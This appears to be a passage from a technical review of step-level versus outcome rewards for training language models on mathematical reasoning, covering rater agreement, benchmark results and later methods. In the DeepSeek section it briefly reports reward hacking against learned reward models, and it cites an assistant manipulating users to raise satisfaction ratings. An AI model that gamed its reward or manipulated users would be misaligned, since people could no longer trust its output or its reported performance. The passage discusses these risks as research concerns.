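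| x⁸ + 3x⁴ − 4 = (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2)(x² + 1)(x + 1)(x − 1), as an opening line | No mistake | Bad if the labeller needs paper to check it |
| "So one possible value of t is t = 5 − 1 = 4", where t must be odd | Arguably a major mistake | Great, as a reasonable attempt |
| "Good job!" | No mistake | Okay |

The factorisation is true and leads directly to the answer, so a DeepMind rater would have no reason to object. But to check it, most people would need to multiply out the five brackets on paper. In Lightman and colleagues' printed solution, the same line follows several steps that derive the brackets one or two at a time, so a reader can confirm it at a glance. Under OpenAI's rule, the line's rating therefore depends on how the solution presents it as well as on whether it is true.

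The step about t, by contrast, could be judged more harshly under DeepMind's instructions than under OpenAI's. The problem asks for an odd number t below 23 for which t(t + 2) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. The number 4 meets the remainder condition but isn't odd, so the model drops it in the next line and looks for another value. A strict DeepMind rater could reject the step because the solution has to abandon it. Another could accept it because the step says only that 4 is "possible". Under OpenAI's instructions, it is acceptable and even desirable to try a sensible value that turns out not to work.

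These differences would seldom have affected DeepMind's data. Steps in grade-school word problems are usually short enough to check in 30 seconds, so a rule about checking time would rarely change a label. It would change labels more often on MATH problems. Depending on the problems chosen, someone studying the labels may therefore be unable to tell whether the labellers applied a particular norm.

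Unlike DeepMind's raters, OpenAI's saw no reference solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one way of solving the problem. The raters did see the correct final answer, which could help them clear up their own misunderstandings.

An abandoned part of DeepMind's study suggests that OpenAI's worry was reasonable. Uesato and colleagues first asked annotators to write a corrected version of each mistaken step. Some corrections stayed too close to the reference solution, even when the model had been following a different but valid approach. The team also found the task hard to explain precisely and had no easy way to measure agreement on it. The researchers don't report the same bias in the labels. But a rater who compares a solution with a reference could be quicker to reject an unfamiliar step, and a learner might then infer a preference for the standard method that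 isn't in the instructions.

### Agreement on wrong answers and right answers

DeepMind tested candidate raters on four solutions for which three of its researchers had agreed on the first major mistake. Candidates had to find that mistake in at least three of the four, and only 21 of 91 passed. DeepMind then assigned 20% of the training problems to two raters each and discarded all the work of the four raters who agreed with others less than 75% of the time. On inspection, those raters had typically made errors, so carelessness explains their disagreements better than a different standard does.

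After this filtering, pairs of raters chose the same first error 92% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.915. Uesato and colleagues say the figure is slightly too high because they used the same problems to decide which raters to remove.

They then used pairs of raters to evaluate their finished models, this time only on solutions with the right final answer. Raters judged whether the whole written solution was correct. The raters agreed 87% of the time, but kappa fell to 0.34.

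The two kappas look much further apart than the two percentages because kappa discounts agreement that could arise by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if raters kept their overall rates for each label but assigned the labels at random. A first error can be in many places, so two raters rarely pick the same one by chance, and the reported figures imply a p_e of about 6%. Most right-answer solutions are sound, so two raters who approve nearly everything will often agree even if they hardly read the solutions. For these solutions, the figures imply a p_e of about 80%, so the observed agreement of 87% is a modest improvement on chance.

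Part of the drop in kappa therefore comes from the change of task, but the raters also disagreed about which solutions with correct answers had faulty reasoning. Uesato and colleagues report a range for each model's trace error, the share of its correctly answered problems whose written reasoning contains a wrong step. The low end counts only solutions that both raters rejected, and the high end counts those that either rater rejected. The range was 7.9% to 31.7% for a model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone, and 0.0% to 6.8% for the model with the lowest trace error. Raters judged about 200 solutions from each model, so about 14 of the second model's solutions were rejected by only one of the two raters.

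Uesato and colleagues suggest that a solution with a wrong answer often contains a fairly clear mistake, while a fault in a solution with a right answer can be more subtle. Disagreement about right-answer solutions is awkward for anyone trying to learn a trainer's norms, because these are the only solutions in which a step label can reject reasoning that the answer check would pass. Such a rejection is the clearest evidence that the trainer cares about more than the answer. If a second rater would usually have accepted the same solution, the rejection may reflect only one person's standard, or a slip.

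OpenAI's data can't show how common this problem is at a larger scale. Phase 2 by design contains few solutions with right answers, so its labels could rarely contradict the outcome.

### Different standards or missed mistakes?

Uesato and colleagues print five randomly chosen solutions in which the final answer was right but an annotator rejected a step. Three contain clear faults. One confuses litres per foot with litres per ten feet, another subtracts 55 instead of 65, and the third rambles about there being "1 boy for every 10 boys".

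The other two are less clear. One is the starfish solution, which the researchers would have accepted despite its blank line. In the other, the annotator rejected a step calculating that 60 cookies at $0.10 each cost $6. That is correct, and the only visible oddity is a calculator entry of .1000000000000002 instead of .1. The researchers don't list this solution as an exception, so they may have agreed with the annotator. Five solutions are far too few for an estimate, but among them the label "incorrect" covered both nonsense and untidy presentation.

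Raters can disagree because they hold different standards or because one of them overlooked something. With enough labels, a learner can average out random slips, but not a difference in standards. If half the raters require a written reason for every inference and the other half don't, a learner that pools their labels will infer a trainer who requires one about half the time, although none of the raters does this.

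More recent collections of human-graded proofs help separate the two causes. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues recruited 13 judges who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stage of selection for it. The judges marked 5,062 proofs written by language models as correct or incorrect and gave reasons. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues had five experts score 435 such proofs from 0 to 7. The annotators for *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) judged answers from models that handle images as well as text. For the older *NaturalProver* (2022), people rated the correctness and usefulness of proofs from much weaker models and identified types of error.

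| Source | What raters judged | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Place of the first error, training data | 92% | 0.915 |
| Uesato and colleagues | Whole solution, right answers only | 87% | 0.34 |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Whole proof, correct or incorrect | 90.4% | about 0.80 (calculated) |
| Ma and colleagues | Whole proof, score from 0 to 7 | 87.5% within one point | – |
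| *Multimodal RewardBench* | Whole answer, correct or incorrect | 75% unanimous among three raters | – |
| *NaturalProver* | Several questions about each proof | – | 0.24 (Fleiss' version, for more than two raters) |

The tasks and scales differ, so the figures cannot be used to rank the studies. Agreement within one point is a lenient test on a scale where many proofs scored near zero. The calculated kappa assumes that 43% of the proofs with two judges were correct, as in the whole corpus. In *NaturalProver*, labellers agreed least on the broad questions of whether a proof was correct and useful, and more on whether it contained a particular type of error. This may be because people can recognise a specific fault more consistently than they can decide how much it matters.

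Dekoninck and colleagues also had a coordinator review their judges' conflicting verdicts. Most arose because one judge had overlooked an error, which clearer instructions could not have prevented. *Multimodal RewardBench*, by contrast, raised unanimous agreement on correctness from 61% to 75% by improving its instructions, so a good part of the original disagreement must have been about what the annotators were supposed to count.

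The order of work may explain the difference. Before full grading began, Dekoninck and colleagues ran a pilot in which four experienced judges graded about 300 proofs, with roughly 35% of them graded twice. The judges helped write the guidelines, which defined what omissions and how many small mistakes a correct proof could contain, to prevent overly strict grading. By the time the main grading started, the team had settled many differences in standards, and most of the remaining disagreements came from oversights. High agreement in such a project shows that experts can learn to apply a shared standard, but not that they would have agreed if each had used their own.

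Agreement also can't reveal mistakes that both judges miss. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that each judge errs on about 5% of proofs, by solving 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p² for the error rate p. The formula assumes that the judges err independently, but many readers probably miss the same subtle errors. If so, two judges would agree on a wrong verdict more often than the formula predicts, and the true error rate would be higher than 5%.

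For one set of contest problems in the corpus, the researchers kept only solutions with correct final answers, the kind DeepMind's raters disagreed about most. When the judges also required a valid proof, the success rate of OpenAI's o3 model fell by almost 30%, compared with 8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. So on harder problems, at least some models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. Dekoninck and colleagues give a single agreement figure for the whole corpus, so it is unclear whether expert judges with careful guidelines agree more than DeepMind's raters did on these cases.

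Other projects put more effort into reaching one agreed label than into measuring disagreement. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), annotators, most of whom had advanced degrees in mathematics, labelled solutions to difficult mathematics problems step by step, with official solutions for reference. After a multi-round pilot, each annotation went through three rounds of human review, and the project took more than 500 hours of work. This procedure should catch many oversights. It also replaces any initial disagreements with a common verdict, so the final labels would give a model trained on them a more uniform standard than the annotators started with.

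### Written marking schemes

A rubric, or written list of grading criteria, can state a standard that the learner would have to infer from a label alone. Ma and colleagues gave their experts a separate marking scheme for each problem. Under one scheme, for a problem about the roots of a polynomial, a solution earns two points for a counting argument and two for proving a general lemma. The scheme also sets norms for how much a proof must explain. A solution can get at most six of the seven points if it reduces the problem to a simpler case without justifying the reduction, and it loses a point for a minor gap.

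Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the schemes, and the experts considered about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality. The researchers told the experts to use a scheme as a detailed reference, not a rigid checklist, so that a valid proof by another method would still earn credit. A learner would miss this flexibility by reading only the schemes, and couldn't tell from the scores alone whether a lost point was for a gap or a false statement.

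*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) uses a rubric that includes several norms beyond truth. Three annotators with degrees in mathematics or related fields scored each solution out of 10. Up to seven points depend on how many of the standard steps the solution covers:

process score = 7 × (M / N)

where N is the number of steps in a reference outline and M is the number that the solution includes correctly. The annotators then added points for the answer and subtracted penalties for redundancy, for the first critical error and for lack of rigour. A solution that gave correct versions of three out of six standard steps would start with 3.5 points, whatever its answer.

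A repetitive solution loses points under this rubric, whereas OpenAI's final scoring counted its idle steps as good. The reference outline also has far more influence here than in OpenAI's project, where labellers never saw a reference solution. An unusual solution could lose most of the seven points unless the annotators can match its steps to the outline. The published score is the average of the three annotators' totals. If one annotator deducts two points for redundancy and the others deduct nothing, the solution loses two thirds of a point, and readers can't tell from the average alone that only one annotator objected.

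## Does step-level feedback make systems reason more reliably?

Step-level feedback could make a system more reliable in three ways. The system might reach the right answer more often, it might write fewer invalid steps, or a reward model might get better at picking a good solution from many samples. An experiment can show any one of these improvements without the others, because a right answer can follow invalid steps, and picking better samples doesn't change the policy that generates them.

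### Grade-school problems: similar answers, different steps

Uesato and colleagues compared ten systems on GSM8K, all built from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. In some, the policy first learned to imitate the dataset's human-written solutions. In the others, the policy was given only five of those solutions, as examples in a prompt, and learned everything else from feedback.

For each test problem, a system wrote 96 solutions and submitted one. Systems without a reward model chose by majority vote, submitting a random solution from those that reached the most common final answer. The other systems used an ORM or a PRM to choose.

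In the table, final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of right answers with a wrong step in the solution, averaged over two raters. The brackets give the range from the share of solutions that both raters rejected to the share that at least one rejected.

| Training of the policy | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
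| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation, then final answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Imitation, then final answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
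| ORM rewards, no imitation | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitation, then ORM rewards | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Imitation, then PRM rewards | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

Step-level feedback made little difference to how often the final answers were right. The two best systems, one trained with an ORM and one with a PRM, differed by 0.2 percentage points, or about three of the 1,319 test problems. Final answers also required much less labelling, at one to four tokens (words or parts of words) each, compared with hundreds for a written solution. On pre-algebra problems from MATH, which none of the models had trained on, the several models tested got between 63% and 68% wrong, with no clear pattern by type of feedback.

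With majority voting, the two policies had almost the same final-answer error, but trace error was 19.8% for the policy trained only on final answers and 11.4% for the policy trained by imitation. With ORM selection, trace error fell to 12.4% and 4.4%, respectively.

The paper's summary compares a best trace error of 12.4% for reinforcement learning directly on final answers with 3.8% for its best process-based method. But the 12.4% came from a policy that had never imitated human solutions. A policy that imitated them first and then trained on final answers reached 3.7% when an ORM chose its solutions. The gap in the summary therefore reflects the lack of human-written reasoning more than the effect of final-answer rewards in general.

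### What the rater ranges allow

Raters judged about 200 solutions from each system, so the gap between 3.4% and 3.8% is less than one solution. The two systems' ranges also overlap almost completely. The study can't show whether an ORM or a PRM leads to fewer bad steps once a policy has learned from human solutions.

The direction of the larger contrasts is more certain than their size. One system uses a policy trained only on final answers, with an ORM choosing among its solutions. The other uses a policy trained by imitation, with a PRM choosing. If a solution counts as faulty only when both raters reject it, the first system has about four faulty solutions and the second has one. If one rejection is enough, the numbers are about 46 and 13. The first system does worse either way, but an estimate of how many bad steps a user would meet depends on which rater is believed.

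When Uesato and colleagues replaced direct rewards for final answers with rewards from an ORM, the average trace error among policies that never imitated human solutions fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They take this as a sign that the ORM had learned something close to step-level feedback. But the share of solutions that both raters rejected rose slightly, from 2.1% to 2.6%, so the improvement came entirely from solutions that one rater rejected and the other accepted. Having fewer of these may still be a real gain in clarity, but it is weaker evidence of a gain in validity.

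### Selection did much of the work

In the table, the policy trained by imitation had a trace error of 11.4% when its solutions were selected by majority vote, 4.4% when they were selected by an ORM and 3.5% when they were selected by a PRM. The policy was the same each time, so the reward models reduced how many bad steps reached the user without changing how often the policy wrote them.

Training the policy further with PRM rewards did not reduce trace error any further; it was 3.8% afterwards. The policy may still have learned to write better steps. Uesato and colleagues measured its trace error only on solutions the PRM had chosen, and a good selector can hide differences between policies.

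For answers, the paper does report what each policy could do without any selection. When the policies that had started with imitation wrote a single solution by always taking the most likely next token, final-answer error was as follows:

| Further training after imitation | Final-answer error, one solution |
|---|---|
| None | 41.1% |
| Final answers | 35.0% |
| PRM rewards | 34.4% |
| ORM rewards | 31.2% |

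PRM rewards helped about as much as plain final-answer rewards, and less than ORM rewards. But this comparison didn't isolate the effect of step labels, because the PRM had few human labels to learn from, started from a trained ORM, and picked one step at a time, whereas the ORM picked among complete solutions. On test problems, picking step by step worked slightly worse than picking among complete solutions. Sometimes all 96 candidates for the next step made the same mistake, which left no valid step to choose.

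Reward model scores can also determine when a system declines to answer. With the imitation policy and the PRM, final-answer error was 14.1% when the system answered everything, 2.7% when it skipped the 30% of problems with the lowest scores, and 1.5% when it skipped half. With an ORM, skipping 30% also reduced this policy's error about fivefold. For the policy trained only on final answers, the reduction was about threefold. Uesato and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a reward model can estimate its confidence better when the policy's right answers usually come with right steps.

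### Harder problems and better selection

Lightman and colleagues tested how well reward models select solutions, not whether they improve the policy that generates them. They tuned the policy briefly on solutions with right answers, but only to teach it the step-by-step format. On 500 MATH problems kept out of training, the process reward model (PRM) picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of problems when choosing from 1,860 samples per problem. The outcome reward model (ORM) did only slightly better than a majority vote. The PRM beat both at every number of samples, and its lead grew as the number rose.

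More samples give a reward model more chances to find a correct solution, but also more chances to score a wrong one too highly. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as the number of samples grew, while the PRM's did not. The paper also includes a very hard problem, simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which the policy solved about once in a thousand attempts. At that rate, 1,860 samples would contain roughly two correct solutions, and the PRM ranked a correct one first.

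The MATH problems had been online for some time and might have been in the models' pretraining data. The team therefore repeated the comparison with questions from recent exams, released after it had compiled that data. Each method chose from 100 samples per question. (The paper's text gives the total as 224 questions, but its counts for the individual exams add up to 234.)

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
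|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM scored highest on every AP exam, which American secondary-school students take for university-level courses, and on the AMC mathematics contests. The ORM did worse than a majority vote on all three AP exams and beat it slightly overall only because of the contest questions. Step labels from mathematics problems thus helped with chemistry and physics too, although those exams also involve a lot of calculation.

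A program graded all these choices by final answer, so if the PRM had picked a solution with a bad step but the right answer, that choice would have counted as a success. The 78.2% therefore measures how often the chosen solutions had the right final answer. The paper does not report their trace error.

### Separating the location of an error from other advantages

Lightman and colleagues give two reasons why their large comparison can't isolate the value of step labels. One is that the two reward models learned from different solutions. The step-level model learned from human-labelled solutions, mostly convincing ones with wrong answers, while the ORM learned from 100 ordinary samples per problem, a training set about ten times as large. The researchers considered training the ORM on the human-labelled solutions alone, but nearly all of those had wrong answers. Adding ordinary samples to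 them brought no improvement.

The other reason is that the answer check passes solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. So the ORM's training data contained errors that the PRM's did not, and those errors could lower the ORM's accuracy even if knowing where a mistake occurred didn't help.

To remove both problems, the team ran a smaller experiment with no new human labels. It used the large PRM as a teacher for small models, which had about 200 times less pretraining compute. Each small reward model learned from the same set of solutions, and only the labels differed:

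- Step labels from the teacher, up to the first step it judged wrong. It counted a step as wrong if it gave the label "negative" a probability above 20%.
- One label per solution from the teacher, which was "correct" only if every step passed.
- One label per solution from the answer check.

The answer check would label the face-mask solution "correct". If the teacher noticed the nonsense about two days in a day, it would label the solution "incorrect" when giving a single label, and would accept the first line and reject the second when labeling each step.

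The researchers varied the training set from 1 to 200 solutions per problem and had each reward model choose from 500 samples. Step labels gave the best results at every size. With the largest training set, the teacher's single labels came second and the answer check came last. The gap between those two shows the harm from accepting solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. Step labels also beat the teacher's single labels, which suggests that knowing where the error is helps too.

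The paper attributes this lead to credit assignment, or working out which part of a solution caused the result. An ORM has to do this on its own. On hard problems, most solutions contain a mistake somewhere, so another label of "incorrect" adds little information.

Lightman and colleagues consider the teacher's single labels the fairer outcome baseline because they think MATH exaggerates the problem of lucky answers, but they leave the choice to the reader. For a trainer who has only an answer key, the answer check is the realistic alternative to step labels, so the larger gap is the relevant one.

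The experiment also compared ways of choosing solutions to label. When four fifths of the training solutions were the most convincing wrong answers, the small PRMs needed about 2.6 times less data for the same accuracy. This estimate comes from comparing the slopes of two fitted lines. The model with the largest training set fell slightly short of the trend.

### Why the two papers seem to disagree

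DeepMind found that both kinds of feedback led to about the same number of right answers, while OpenAI found a clear advantage for step labels. OpenAI attributes the difference to scale. In its small experiment, a reward model trained on a few step labels was about as accurate as one trained on many outcome labels, and step labels gave better accuracy when both models had many labels.

This fits the amounts of data DeepMind used. Its ORM could learn from about 680,000 program-checked solutions (96 samples for each of 7,118 training problems). Its PRM learned from 1,560 human-labeled solutions. OpenAI's PRM had about 75,000, or 48 times as many.

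Besides using more data, though, OpenAI used a stronger base model and harder problems. The stronger model is an unlikely explanation, since step labels also helped weak models in the small experiment. But that experiment used only MATH problems, so it can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of harder problems. Neither team tested this on GSM8K, but if step labels help most where wrong solutions are common and hard to diagnose, even 75,000 labelled solutions might have made little difference there.

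The disagreement is also limited to how often the final answers were right. DeepMind did find a difference in the written steps, but OpenAI did not measure them.

### The turn to outcome rewards

OpenAI called its result a "negative alignment tax" because a method it considered safer also performed better, which would give developers a reason to adopt it. Two years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek took the opposite approach with one of the best-known reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. The reward added a score for a right answer to one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format, without assessing the reasoning steps.

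For each question, the policy wrote a group of 16 solutions. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each solution's reward with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here rᵢ is the reward of solution i, and Aᵢ is its "advantage", which determines how strongly training makes that solution more or less likely. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, so training reinforces any bad steps in a correct solution as much as the good ones.

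On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, the share of correct answers from a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. A majority vote across attempts raised it to 86.7%. The policy itself improved greatly compared with the founding experiments, and training used no human verdicts on steps.

DeepSeek gave three reasons for not using a PRM:

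- In large-scale reinforcement learning, a policy can learn to get high scores from a learned reward model without solving more problems, which researchers call reward hacking.
- Keeping the reward model up to date takes a lot of computing power.
- A second model makes the training process more complicated.

All three objections also apply to ORMs, and DeepSeek avoided both kinds of reward model. The objections concern training a policy against a learned score, and they leave open whether step labels contain useful information. DeepSeek also avoided prescribing how the model should reason, because it suspected that reasoning patterns defined by humans would limit what the model could discover. OpenAI, by contrast, had counted a human-endorsed process as an advantage of step labels.

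DeepMind's earlier results had favoured learned rewards. Without imitation, ORM rewards led to a final-answer error of 13.8%, against 16.6% for direct rewards. But DeepMind's policies went through only five rounds of search and training, while R1-Zero went through 10,400 training steps with 512 solutions each, or about 5.3 million in total. A reward model flaw that does little harm in a short training run could do much more in a long one. DeepSeek saw something similar when it later used reward models for general helpfulness and safety. It limited the preference rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

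DeepSeek kept some standards for written reasoning. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For its successor, R1, the company added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable text. The language standard concerns style, and a program could check it without anyone labelling steps.

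Uesato and colleagues had already recommended outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. They also warned that mathematics is a favourable case for outcome feedback, because a wrong step usually spoils the answer. In other settings, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome. For example, an assistant might raise its satisfaction ratings by manipulating users.

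### Using a PRM when every answer is wrong

If all the solutions GRPO samples for a hard problem are wrong, their rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the reward. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) of getting all the solutions in a group of 16 wrong. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model initially got no reward on 45.6% of the MATH problems, and still got none on 39.9% after one pass through the training data.

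Their method uses a PRM only for those problems. If at least one solution in the group is right and at least one is wrong, training proceeds as in ordinary GRPO. If all are wrong, the PRM scores their steps, and each step receives the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps:

cⱼ = rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + r_S

where rⱼ is the score of step j and S is the number of steps. The method then subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose one wrong solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and another has 0.2 and 0.3. The sums are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1 for the first, and 0.5 and 0.3 for the second, with an average of 0.72. Training then makes the first two steps of the first solution more likely and the other three steps less likely.

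If scores are never negative, summing them means that an early step can't receive less credit than a later one in the same solution, and that a long solution can have a larger total than a short one. A poor opening step followed by many acceptable ones could therefore get more credit than a sound final step.

The averages below are calculated from the published scores of the 1.5-billion-parameter model and give equal weight to six mathematics benchmarks. All methods started from the same model.

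| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, answers only | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO (a corrected version of GRPO), answers only | 26.6% |
| PRM scores only, multiplied into one reward | 10.0% |
| The same, used only when every answer is wrong | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step rewards, used for every problem | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

When a process reward model (PRM) replaced the answer check, accuracy collapsed, as DeepSeek had warned. Most of the benefit came from deciding when to use the PRM. Even the crude multiplied score beat ordinary GRPO when the researchers used it only on problems with no right answer.

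Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of about 20% for this model and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters. These figures match the averages of the relative gains on each benchmark. In percentage points, the average gains over GRPO are 3.0 and 1.6. The larger model's AIME score rose from 6.67% to 10%, a relative gain of 50% from solving one more of the 30 problems. Against Dr. GRPO, the smaller model's average gain is only 1.2 points, and Dr. GRPO scored higher on the MATH test problems (44.4% against 41.6%). The results support a modest improvement in answers.

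To check the written steps, the researchers scored solutions with a second PRM that wasn't used in training. VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.142, against 0.033 for the policy trained only on multiplied PRM scores. Both policies got under 2% of the answers right in this test, so the scores come mostly from failed solutions. The comparison doesn't include a policy trained on answers alone, so it can't show whether step feedback improved the steps relative to ordinary GRPO. It also relies on a model's judgement, whereas DeepMind had people read the solutions.

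The design also gives little reason to expect lower trace error. VeriGate never uses the PRM to choose between two solutions with right answers. If a group contained the face-mask solution, a sound solution and some with wrong answers, the face-mask solution and the sound one would receive the same advantage.

### Adding step scores to the outcome reward

A reward that includes both signals for every solution can prefer the sound one. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, used such a reward for data-analysis agents, which write code, run it, read the output and decide what to do next. Their total reward gives equal weight to the outcome and the average step score:

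r_total = 0.5 · r_outcome + 0.5 · (average step score)

Step scores lie between 0 and 1. If the PRM's score for the last step disagrees with the outcome, the outcome replaces it. With an outcome reward of 0 or 1, this guarantees that solutions with right answers score above 0.5 and those with wrong answers score below 0.5. For example, a right answer with step scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1 earns 0.625, while a wrong answer with step scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0 earns 0.375. Step scores therefore affect a solution's rank only among solutions with the same result.

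With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 78.73% of questions correctly on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench, two data-analysis benchmarks. It beat the same model trained on outcomes alone. The outcome-only model's outputs also became less varied, and it stopped improving after about 200 training steps, while the model with step rewards kept improving. The researchers think the finer reward encouraged it to explore more. These scores again measure answers, so they don't show whether the intermediate analysis became more valid, even though the reward could have favoured that.

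The same study gives reason for caution about selecting among solutions. It tested different methods of choosing from up to 16 solutions that a large policy model wrote for each task in DABStep, a benchmark of multi-step data analysis.

| Method of choice | 4 samples | 8 samples | 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 34.7% | 37.1% | 38.0% |
| Mathematics PRM, 72 billion parameters | 30.2% | 31.3% | 29.1% |
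| DataPRM, 4 billion parameters | 37.1% | 39.8% | 40.9% |

The mathematics PRM did worse than a simple vote, and it did worse with 16 samples to choose from than with eight. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to its standard for a good step. An agent that hasn't read a file may guess a column name, get an error message and then look up the real name. General PRMs gave such steps low scores even in solutions that ended correctly. They also missed "silent" errors, where code runs without an error message but does the wrong thing, such as producing a map without the zone the agent reported drawing.

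DataPRM, the team's own reward model, can run code to check a result. A correct step scores 1, a step with a mistake the agent can correct scores 0.5, and a step with a mistake it can't recover from scores 0. OpenAI also told its labellers to approve reasonable attempts that fail, so the idea isn't new, but what counts as reasonable depends on the task. On a second benchmark, ScienceAgentBench, DataPRM scored 25.6% with 16 samples and a majority vote scored 23.1%, a difference of two tasks out of 78.

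### Using step scores to decide what to try

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL*, used step scores to choose which attempts to continue, but not in the reward. Their method starts four attempts at a task and pauses at regular intervals to score the unfinished ones. It continues each of the most promising attempts in two different ways, lets average ones go on, and stops any that score more than 0.5 below the median on a scale from 0 to 1. GRPO then trains the policy on the whole group, including the stopped attempts, with rewards that depend only on the outcome.

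The team tested the method on FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes, and on SWE-Bench, where agents fix faults in real software. The method raised success rates by up to 9.3 percentage points on FrozenLake and up to 5.0 on SWE-Bench. The FrozenLake scorer was a simple formula based on the rewards so far and the distance to the goal, so the gain there came from measuring progress, without judging whether the reasoning was valid. For SWE-Bench, the team tried both a PRM and a language model that judged whether an attempt was likely to succeed.

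Using step scores this way avoids rewarding the policy for earning high step scores, which was DeepSeek's main worry. The scorer's standards still affect training, because they determine which attempts get more continuations. But an attempt that passes the final tests after an unsound step receives the same reward as one that was sound throughout.

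## Can a system work out the step standards from outcome feedback alone?

An ORM is trained only on whether solutions reach the right answer, but Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that its predictions for individual steps resembled human raters' labels. They tested this on 162 solutions with 913 steps in total, where each step had one label from the answer check and one from human raters. The ORM agreed with the human labels on 85% of the steps and with the answer-check labels on only 77%, even though it had been trained on labels of the answer-check kind.

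The position of the steps could explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it, because the researchers got similar results when they compared only the last step of each solution, where the ORM's input includes all the reasoning. Position could matter for earlier steps because if a solution goes wrong at step 4, the answer check also labels steps 1 to 3 "incorrect", though nothing in them shows the later mistake. An ORM that scored those steps as promising would agree with the raters and disagree with the answer check.

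They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. To check "12" directly, the ORM would have to solve the face-mask problem internally. Learning what the steps of successful solutions look like is simpler. Trace error fell when an ORM chose among solutions, which supports this explanation because checking answers alone can't distinguish between solutions that reach the right answer.

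Uesato and colleagues caution that the result may not hold elsewhere. It may depend on how hard it is for the model to reach the answer without written reasoning, and on how rarely wrong steps lead to right answers. On true-or-false questions, for example, a guess is right half the time, so outcome feedback would label many bad arguments correct. The result may not hold for hard mathematics either. In Lee and Hockenmaier's survey, about half of the correct answers to olympiad-level problems came with invalid reasoning.

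DeepMind's human labels were also fairly easy for an ORM to match, because the rule about major mistakes already referred to reaching the correct solution. An ORM would be less likely to match raters who also rejected true steps for taking too long to check.

The 85% measures how closely "leads to the right answer" matched DeepMind's rule on grade-school problems. It doesn't show that the feedback revealed the trainer's norms, because the ORM learned from an answer key.

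### From an ORM's score to step labels

The method in *AutoPSV* (2024) turns an ORM's scores into explicit step labels. Because an ORM's score estimates the chance of success (the paper proves this for optimal training), a sharp fall suggests that the latest step did some damage. The method measures the relative change:

Δ = (score after step t+1 − score after step t) / score after step t

It then labels the first step where the score falls by a large enough percentage as the first error. If the scores after three steps are 0.80, 0.76 and 0.30, the changes are −5% and −61%. With a threshold of 50%, it labels the third step as the first error.

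This procedure detects steps that make success less likely. A true step that begins a hopeless approach can lower the score as much as a false one, and a garbled sentence may not lower it at all if solutions with such sentences usually end correctly. The standard behind the labels therefore overlaps with truth and progress but leaves out how easy a step is to check and how it is written.

### What the theory proves

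Experiments can't easily show whether outcome feedback is harder to learn from in principle or whether current methods make poor use of it. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie address the question mathematically. Their learner receives only the sum of each solution's step rewards. It fits a function that assigns a reward to each step, so that the rewards for each solution add up as closely as possible to the observed total.

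Their main theorem limits how wrong the fitted rewards can be about a policy π. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|R| / δ) / n )

J(π) is the policy's true average total reward, and Ĵ(π) is its average total reward according to the fitted step rewards. H is the number of steps, n is the number of labelled solutions, and |R| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, which must include the true one. ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor".

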